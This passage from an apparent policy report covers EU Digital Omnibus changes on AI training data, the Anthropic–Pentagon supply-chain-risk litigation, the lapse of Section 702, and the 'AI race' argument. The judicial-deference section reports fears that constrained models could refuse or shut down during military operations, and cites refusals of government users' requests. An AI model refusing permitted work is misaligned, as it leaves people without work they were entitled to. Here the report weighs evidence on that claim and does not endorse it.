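Several of the changes have little to do with AI. For example, companies would report fewer data breaches to the authorities, and websites would show fewer cookie banners. The bill tries to protect Europeans from foreign competitors by restricting data sharing. A company that must share data under EU law could refuse to disclose trade secrets if they were likely to reach firms in countries with weak legal protection.

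The most far-reaching change the Commission proposed to the GDPR was to the definition of personal data, which currently covers any information about a person who can be identified. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal for a company that had no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could. Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its records by replacing patients' names with numbers, keeps the list that links the two, and sends the records to an AI company. The records would still be personal data for the hospital, but the GDPR might not apply to the AI company's use of them. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* says the change is meant to allow AI companies "greater flexibility in using such data".

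Another clause, Article 88c, covered data that remained personal. A company developing or operating AI could rely on legitimate interest to process such data "where appropriate", unless another law explicitly required consent or the person's rights outweighed the company's interest. The company would have to limit the data it used, tell people more about what it was doing and give them an unconditional right to object. The Commission made a drafting error in one of these safeguards. Read literally, it protects people against the "non-disclosure" of data left inside a model, rather than its disclosure. The error was still in a Council draft six months later.

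The bill also covered sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a training set even though the developer does not need it. Developers would have to try to keep such data out and delete any they found. If deletion took disproportionate effort, for example because it meant rebuilding the model, they could instead prevent the model from revealing the data.

### How the legitimate-interest test works

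The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) sets out the three conditions a company must already meet to rely on legitimate interest. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest and need the data for that purpose, and the interests or fundamental rights of the person whose data it uses must not override the company's interest.

Suppose a French company runs a discussion forum and wants to train a chatbot on everything its members have posted publicly since 2008. In 2011, when she was 15, a member named Claire wrote under her real name about a quarrel with her parents.

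The company can probably meet the first condition, because building a better chatbot is a lawful commercial aim. The second is harder to meet. If the chatbot would learn just as well from posts without names and phone numbers, the company does not need those details and should remove them. It should also consider whether a selection of the posts would be enough.

The third condition usually decides the matter. Claire was a child in 2011 and could hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on her post. The very large number of posts used also counts against the company. But the posts are public, and the company can write to its members, filter out personal details and leave out anyone who objects. The Council's draft also lets a company count benefits to society, such as making a service accessible to more people. A careful company might conclude that it could use adults' advice about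 repairing bicycles but should leave out children's posts.

The right to object will not help Claire if she no longer uses the email address she gave the forum. She is even worse off if a different company copies the forum from the web, since it has no relationship with her and may have no way to contact her. If she had written about depression, the stricter rules on health data would also apply.

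The company carries out this test itself, and a regulator or court might not challenge the result until the model is finished. Article 88c would have settled the first question in the company's favour and left the other two open. But naming AI in the law might have encouraged regulators to give the company's interest more weight when answering the third.

### How governments removed the AI clause and brought it back

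EU laws need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the 27 national governments negotiate. The Council's version changed a great deal in eight months.

The data protection authorities were the first to object to the new definition of personal data. On 10 February 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion opposing it. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as Lexie White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

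The Council's first draft, dated ten days after the opinion, dropped the new definition. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of groups that campaign on digital rights, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second draft, in April, also removed Article 88c, which Agence Europe reported under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the Council reopened the question five weeks later. Tar and Newman (2026) reported that a draft of 21 May had new language on AI and legitimate interest.

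The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) put that language in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law but are not binding as articles are. The recital copied much of Article 88c but left out the extra transparency and the unconditional right to object. It therefore gave companies less legal certainty and the public fewer safeguards than the Commission had proposed.

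People who wanted reform were unhappy. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council had moved what remained of the reforms into recitals and guidance from the Data Protection Board, while expanding the Board's powers. At the end of June, Germany and seven other countries, including Italy and Poland, got the Council's decision postponed, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). AAVIT and more than 30 other industry associations had signed a joint appeal and welcomed the delay.

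Ireland then took over the chair of the Council from Cyprus. Liberties, a civil liberties group, had thought in June that Ireland might keep a low profile to improve its image as a haven for large technology companies. Instead, the Irish government proposed putting AI training back into an article, now numbered 88 bis. ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, pointed out in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that Ireland's draft lacked several of the Commission's safeguards, including the exclusion for children and the right to object. The GDPR's general instruction to take particular care with children remained.

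Some governments resisted. Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real people's data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should not have special rules for one technology (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Several countries pressed for a right to object, and Ireland added one. The Council agreed its position on 21 October.

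The table compares the main versions.

| Version | Definition of personal data | AI training | Sensitive data left in training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 19 November 2025 | Narrower: data is not personal for a company that cannot identify the person | Article 88c allows legitimate interest, with an unconditional right to object | Delete it, or shield it if deletion takes disproportionate effort |
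| Council draft, 15 April 2026 | Existing definition, with a new article on pseudonymisation | No special article | Exception covers only accidental leftovers and excludes what users type into a chatbot |
| Council draft, 21 May 2026 | As in April | A recital mentions legitimate interest, without the unconditional right to object | As in April |
| Council position, 21 October 2026 | Existing definition, with Article 25a on pseudonymised data | Article 88 bis allows legitimate interest, with the GDPR's ordinary right to object | Exception covers only accidental leftovers; delete them, or keep them out of the model's answers if that is impossible |

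The October text keeps the existing definition but restores part of the Commission's idea. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that under Article 25a, pseudonymised records would not be personal data for an outside company that could not identify the people in them. The AI company that received the hospital's numbered records might therefore fall outside the GDPR after all. But if the company passed the records to someone who could identify the patients, the GDPR would apply again. A contractor that handled the records on the hospital's behalf would always have to comply.

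Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany did so because its government wanted stronger protection for trade secrets and a study of how the new cookie rules would affect business, not to defend privacy. The government had earlier asked for further cuts to people's rights against AI companies.

The governments also rejected the one part of the package that privacy groups had liked, a rule requiring websites to respect a tracking preference that users set once in their browser. Germany and France had warned that the rule could damage the European economy. The governments thus gave up a new privacy protection for the sake of competitiveness, though not in AI.

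### Does the clause only confirm what companies already do?

The most vocal opponent of Article 88 bis is noyb, a group led by the Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems. In September, noyb's *KI* (2026) called the Irish draft a "digital expropriation" of Europeans and warned that companies could use anything people had ever typed into a social network, including decades-old messages. After the October vote, noyb argued that using personal data "in the context of AI" would automatically be lawful, and that the safeguards the Council had added only referred to duties the GDPR already imposes.

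Cornelißen, by contrast, reads the same article as settling a dispute among lawyers over whether companies may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, as they often do now. On this reading, the balancing test would still apply because it is part of the legitimate interest ground, so the forum company would still have to weigh Claire's interests against its own.

This makes noyb's claim that such use would be lawful "automatically" look exaggerated, but its criticism of the safeguards is more convincing. The Commission had offered an unconditional right to object in exchange for the new clause. The ordinary GDPR right lets people object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons to continue. The Council kept the benefit for companies and dropped much of what people would have received in return. The teachers' federation made noyb's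 main point more carefully, saying that the law might create a presumption that AI training is valuable to society and so tilt the balance before anyone looks at the particular case.

The clause cannot both greatly help European AI and change little for the people whose data it covers, which is a problem for the bill's supporters as well. If companies already train on old posts under legitimate interest, the clause will give them little new data, and its main benefit will be fewer lawsuits. That could still matter to a small company that cannot afford a long dispute with a regulator. But if the clause would make much more data available, it would reduce privacy more than a clarification would.

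Noerr says consent is barely workable for AI training, which is plausible because no company could get permission from everyone whose name appears on the public web. This supports having some other legal ground, but it doesn't justify denying people an unconditional right to object. Even some lawyers who advise businesses dislike the drafting. Lokke Moerel, of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, thought the Commission's AI clauses would create more problems than they solved.

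European companies also would probably not gain the most. American companies hold far more of Europeans' posts, messages and photographs than European companies do, and they have the money and computing power to train on them. noyb expects the change to help American companies more than their European competitors, and Bruegel expected the same of looser rules in general.

Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that businesses invest in markets where the protections are dependable. This extends Bruegel's case for trust from consumers to businesses.

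### Why the AI Act duties went first

The other half of the Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, is already law. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and they took effect in July.

The law postpones the rules for high-risk AI. The first group of these rules was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The second group, for AI that serves as a safety component in products, is delayed by a year to August 2028. The law also weakens companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. It is stricter in one respect, as it bans AI tools for making sexual deepfakes.

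The law firm Noerr says the delay happened because the Commission was late preparing the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Rivalry was not the only reason, and perhaps not the main one. Noerr also doubts that later deadlines would do much for innovation.

Still, the EU took about eight months to postpone the high-risk rules and has spent longer arguing about the GDPR. The high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply, so nobody lost a protection they were already using. People have used the GDPR since 2018, and regulators and campaigners have years of experience defending it. Data protection is also a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so judges could strike down a law that weakened it too much. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that safeguards are most vulnerable after a legislature passes them but before they take effect.

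### What the Parliament has to decide

The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the data bill. The two members leading the work disagree about the bill's purpose. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, told a consumer group's meeting that there could be no compromise on data protection and that she could not imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out fundamental rights. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants what she calls a real deregulation agenda. She believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

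Salla shares noyb's worry about who would benefit. She would like European companies to use European data at home, and has suggested including the data in trade talks with the United States so that American companies would at least have to pay for it. But the October clause treats developers in Paris and California the same. A legislature that wanted to help only its own companies would have to write a different law, which would probably draw complaints from trading partners.

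In early October, Kaljurand and Salla were working through more than 1,500 amendments. The Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027. Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin only after that, and any clause could still change.

The debate has moved beyond AI training. In November, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reported on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the bill would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain the data the company holds on them and defend their rights at work. The bill would make it easier for companies to refuse such requests. Those drivers could lose a privacy safeguard through a bill meant to make Europe more competitive, even though their requests do not slow AI development.

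## Can courts and legislatures refuse security demands for surveillance?

American courts and legislators can refuse security demands for surveillance, and in 2026 some of them did. A federal judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. Congress let the surveillance authority in Section 702 lapse. But neither refusal had ended any surveillance by early December, because an appeals court had sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case and intelligence agencies were still collecting messages under Section 702.

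Since 2001, Congress has been slower to cut back surveillance than to expand it. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Officials later persuaded a secret court that the act's section on business records let the NSA collect most Americans' phone records, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents to journalists. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and a month later Congress voted to end it in the USA Freedom Act. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to request those linked to particular people or numbers. This change came almost fourteen years after the Patriot Act and dealt with only part of what Snowden had exposed. Section 702, the legal basis for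 many of the other activities, stayed in force.

### What AI changes about data the government already has

Most American limits on surveillance, including the warrant requirement, apply when the government obtains information. Fewer rules govern what an agency does with records it already holds or has bought from a data broker. This gap mattered less when officials had to find time to read the records themselves.

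Suppose an analyst needs four hours to combine one person's phone locations, purchases and social media posts into a profile. A thousand full-time analysts could profile about half a million people a year, so they would have to choose whom to investigate. Profiling all 340 million Americans would take them almost 700 years. If an AI model could do the same work for ten cents a person, profiling the whole country would cost $34 million.

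A model can also identify people in records without names. A phone that is at one house every night and at one school every weekday probably belongs to a teacher who lives in that house. The model can check the address against property records and then look for the same phone at a protest or a clinic, all with records that may be lawful to hold.

Anthropic raised this problem with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company believed that existing law was not written with AI's surveillance abilities in mind. It also worried that an official might ask Claude about one suspect and accidentally receive far more information about other Americans than the official wanted or the law allowed. Across the whole population, a system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag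 about 340,000 Americans.

A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes protects privacy no better than the law does. If an agency can legally buy people's location histories, it can probably also legally use a model to analyze all of them.

### How the Pentagon came to blacklist Anthropic

The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for most of 2025. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than the public one. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

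That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of the same date comes closest in this dispute to making the race argument. A passage quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian* ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems do not reliably do what people intend. The passage does not name China.

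Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to the country, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shutting it out of government work. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

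Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating the contract, sent Amodei new wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's formal letters reached the company later that day.

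The letters cited two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures later that month. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that an American company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government. She noted that the government had never before applied the label to a domestic company.

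On 8 April three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the label in the other case. They compared the financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

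### Why two courts reached opposite results

Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the label by two votes to one. The two courts applied laws with similar purposes but different wording.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence procurement provision that followed a 2010 Senate report | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
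| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the government may do | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with a supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
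| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Label unlawful | Label lawful |

The older law's reference to "an adversary" helped Anthropic. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions attributed the danger to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin found that an American company that openly insisted on contract terms did not fit that description.

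The majority's reading of the words "any person" and "manipulate" gave the Pentagon more latitude, as explained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. To "manipulate" a product could simply mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its use could mean to decline permission. On this reading, a supplier's motive doesn't matter, so Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk because it limited what Claude would do, even if it wished the country no harm.

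Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded, partly from the law's history, that Congress had been thinking of "nefarious actors" who use deception. She also thought the majority's definition was much too broad, because it makes a contractor a risk as soon as the contractor is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that Congress's words describe different threats from the one the majority drew from a dictionary definition.

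Henderson's point matters for privacy because a company that writes a limit on surveillance into its contract is acting openly, unlike a spy who hides a flaw in a computer chip. The government can read the limit and buy something else. If the majority is right, it can also use a law about sabotage to exclude the company, including as a subcontractor. Lawfare notes that the 2018 law could extend such an exclusion to all federal contracts.

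Because the statutes are worded differently, both rulings on them could stand. The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile because they concern the same events. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In a four-page memorandum, the main written justification for the label, the Pentagon complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit instead attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to accept an essential contract term. Lin also held that the company should have had a chance to respond beforehand, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to object.

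### How much the judges deferred on national security

Both courts accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but Lin checked the Pentagon's claims against its conduct. She thought officials who truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to compel the company's services a few days earlier, continued negotiating afterwards, or sought its help with Mythos. The NSA had begun using that model by about mid-April, according to news reports she cited.

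The technical evidence also weakened the Pentagon's case. Anthropic cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. The memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the government's lawyers had stopped relying on that claim by the time of the August ruling. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The law also required the Pentagon to conclude that no less drastic measure was reasonably available. It could have simply stopped buying Claude, and Lin found no record of which alternatives it had considered.

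The D.C. Circuit's majority gave the Pentagon's fears more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

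There was little evidence that Claude in particular would refuse unexpectedly in combat, though anyone who depends on an AI system there has good reason to fear it. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited to Lin came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before it imposed the label, that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That would be a reason to test every supplier's model before using it, which the Pentagon already does.

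The better argument for the Pentagon is that the president should decide, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can decline the government's business but cannot expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

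This argument is more persuasive for a battlefield than for surveillance at home. Generals may need an answer within minutes, but Congress has time to debate a programme that searches millions of Americans' records. Voters also cannot hold anyone accountable for a secret programme, as the years before Snowden showed. Still, even someone who accepts Thayer's principle can reject the label. The Pentagon can insist on its own terms and buy from another company. Anthropic never disputed this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a replacement.

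### What one company's refusal can achieve

Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance. Lin wrote in March that this public policy question was not for her to answer, and that the Pentagon was free to find a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. Even if Anthropic won completely and kept its right to refuse, Americans would therefore be no safer from surveillance with another company's model.

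OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo to his staff as "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day it won the business he had lost, so his description is weak evidence of what the deal allowed. But Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in any Pentagon contract for AI services, and he said other suppliers had never shared Anthropic's concerns. Some employees of OpenAI and Google did share them, and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

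Competition between American companies thus weakened safeguards much as the race argument expects competition between countries to. A company that keeps a safeguard loses the contract to one that doesn't, so the safeguard protects people only if every company keeps it. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies will consider that loss when deciding whether to refuse a Pentagon request.

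A contractual limit would be hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted it. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude Gov, and Lin described the company's usage policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. The company would probably learn of a forbidden surveillance programme only from a leak or an inspector's report.

Anthropic's position also shows that people can want to win the AI race without accepting it as a reason for domestic surveillance. The company wants a longer American lead over China and was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude to spy on foreigners, refusing only surveillance of Americans. In a January essay that became part of the court record, Amodei called for a hard line against abuses of AI "within democracies".

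On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that leaving the ruling in place would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

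If both rulings stand, Anthropic will have recovered much of its other business but not its military work. Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the order that contractors avoid the company entirely, but the Pentagon may still bar Claude from its own systems and from work that contractors do for it.

### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress can set limits that bind every agency and supplier, and it had an opportunity in 2026, when Section 702 was due to expire. Officials can search the messages they collect under the law for those of particular Americans, and reformers have long wanted to require a warrant to do so.

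Congress created Section 702 in 2008 and, until 2026, renewed it each time it was due to expire. That year the House of Representatives voted 235 to 191 to renew it, but a Senate vote on 5 June failed. The law lapsed on 12 June, the same day that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5.

The expiry date mattered because opponents of Section 702 needed only to block its renewal, either by preventing a majority from forming or by stopping a bill from getting through the Senate. To end an ordinary surveillance law, opponents have to pass a new one, usually over a president's objections. Sampat recommended expiry dates for restrictions on research for much the same reason.

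Democratic support for the law collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte in the spring to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Pulte was a mortgage official known for his loyalty to the president. Distrust of him seems to have been decisive, since objections to warrantless searches were much older and had not prevented earlier renewals. Some Democrats had apparently been willing to give these powers to intelligence professionals but not to Pulte.

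Principle still mattered, since Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, has campaigned for years to change the law, and the warrant requirement has support in both parties. Wyden and his allies offered a detailed alternative to renewal, and the Pulte appointment won them support from colleagues who might otherwise have voted to leave the law unchanged.

Rivalry with China and competition in AI do not appear to have decided the matter. The public dispute was about warrants, purchases from data brokers and the president's power. Legislators who believed that any limit on surveillance would help China win would probably not have let the law expire during the AI race. AI came up more indirectly, through worries about what agencies can do with large collections of data. For example, Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) cited the public outcry over Flock cameras, which record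 passing cars' number plates and make them searchable.

The lapse is only a mild test of Congress's resolve, however, because it had little effect on the intelligence agencies. A special court approves Section 702 collection for up to a year at a time, and its existing orders remain valid until 17 March 2027, so the agencies could keep collecting for about nine months after the law expired. A senator who voted no in June could be fairly sure that the vote would not immediately interrupt the NSA's surveillance of terrorists or Chinese hackers.

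### The fight over renewal

Supporters of Section 702 tried again to renew it after the November elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They wanted to act before the new members take their seats in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

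Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees also wanted a quick renewal, although their party was about to take control. Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, who is in line to lead the House committee, warned that Congress would pass "a very different 702" if it waited until 2027. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia agreed that renewal should come in 2026. Himes's warning is good evidence that the new Congress might restrict the law, since he knows his colleagues well and does not want them to restrict it.

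Demand Progress and 26 other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. Jason Pye of the Due Process Institute said Congress should not renew the law without a warrant requirement and a ban on buying Americans' information from data brokers. In December dozens of House members from both parties also asked for a separate vote, according to Common Dreams' *Lawmakers Warn Against Warrantless Spying Powers Attached to Any Must-Pass Bills* (2026).

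The proposal on data brokers would limit AI surveillance more than the warrant requirement would. The warrant requirement would cover only messages collected under Section 702, while a ban on purchases from brokers would stop agencies from acquiring much of the data that any company's model could combine into profiles of ordinary Americans. Anthropic tried to set a similar limit by contract, but it would have applied only to one customer's use of one product.

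### Which refusal is likely to last?

The resistance in both cases fits Friedberg's explanation of why the United States did not become a garrison state, because opponents could resist through several divided institutions and a business had its own interests to defend. Anthropic won in San Francisco on free speech, fair procedure and the limits of a procurement law, but no judge found that Americans had a right not to have a model search their data. In Congress, by contrast, opponents argued about privacy itself, although distrust of Pulte and the president brought in many of the votes.

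Distrust of particular people does not last. Democratic support for Section 702 began to recover within months, at least among the party's intelligence specialists, and a new president with a respected intelligence chief could win back many more Democrats. But legislators can turn such distrust into lasting rules if they act before it fades, as they did in 2015. That year's limits on collecting phone records remained in force after the president who signed them had left office and most people had forgotten the scandal.

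A court victory is more stable in one way, because a precedent also binds officials who weren't involved in the case. If the full D.C. Circuit sides with Anthropic, later administrations will find it harder to punish companies that refuse surveillance work. They will still be able to buy from companies that accept it, and Congress could rewrite the 2018 law to allow the punishment. If the full court lets the September ruling stand, suppliers will have to consider the risk of exclusion whenever they propose a privacy clause.

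Congress has less time than the judges. If the renewal does not pass with the defence bill, the new members will have about ten weeks between taking their seats in early January and 17 March, when the court orders expire. During those weeks, voting against renewal will start to have real consequences because collection would soon stop, and supporters will probably mention China more often.

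## Who makes the race argument, and do voters accept the trade?

American technology companies have made the race argument since at least 2018, often when legislators were considering rules that would cost them money. Most voters reject the trade when pollsters ask them about it directly. The Senate also refused in 2025 to suspend state AI laws, although supporters said the country needed the suspension to beat China.

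### From break-ups to training data

In April 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. He argued that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A photographer captured his notes for the hearing, which included the reply "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook.

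The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, has collected later examples. In 2021 CCIA, the trade association that later supported Anthropic in court, published a paper on the national security dangers of several antitrust bills. Twelve former senior defence officials then made a similar case in a letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

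The most direct use of the race argument against privacy law came in 2022, when Congress was considering the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have been the country's first general privacy law. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, warned that the bill could make American companies less competitive during "a global race with China". Politicians from California objected that it would override their state's stronger protections. The bill never became law, though rivalry with China was probably not the main reason.

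The argument became common in Congress as chatbots spread. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes a belief, which it calls AI nationalism, that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. One speaker told senators to weigh abuses of the technology against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area".

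The companies also began asking for more. By 2025, the AI Now Institute was describing an "AI arms race 2.0", in which the industry used rivalry between nations to seek investment and subsidies as well as to resist regulation.

### What OpenAI and Google asked for

OpenAI's 13 March 2025 submission to the White House is an unusually full example of the race argument. In response to the government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) proposed changes to state regulation, export controls, copyright, construction and government purchasing. Transformer counted more than 30 references to China in the submission, with at least one in every proposal.

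OpenAI's strongest claim was about training data. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American companies could not rely on fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Fair use is the American rule that lets people use some copyrighted work without permission. OpenAI was mainly arguing against authors and publishers, but in the same submission it also complained that state AI laws might reduce the quality and amount of training data, and asked for more access to data that the government holds or supports.

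In the same document, OpenAI treated privacy as an American advantage. It warned that users of the free models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave up their "privacy and security", because Chinese law could force the company to hand over their data. It also proposed that close allies ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy. So OpenAI presented weak privacy both as a reason to avoid Chinese AI and, in effect, as a source of China's strength.

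OpenAI exaggerated when it said the AI race would be "effectively over" without fair use access to copyrighted works. Fan and colleagues trained small models without data from websites that had blocked AI companies' crawlers, and the models lost little general knowledge. Losing every copyrighted work would be a much greater restriction, but OpenAI did not estimate how much that would weaken its models.

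Google said in its submission that copyright and privacy rules can "impede appropriate access to data", according to Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan*, and asked for a federal privacy framework that would separate publicly available data from data that identifies people. Much of the data on the public web is both, so the effect on privacy would depend on which category took priority.

### Can a self-serving argument be true?

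Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, has examined this history with several co-authors. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a race with China to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a Transformer article based on the group's work, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on using AI across the economy and does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore.

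One episode suggests that at least some of the alarm was salesmanship. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. An official later concluded that he was using the claim as a sales pitch.

The critics also have funding ties. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded two of the research groups that influenced President Biden's limits on chip sales to China, which relied on another version of the race argument.

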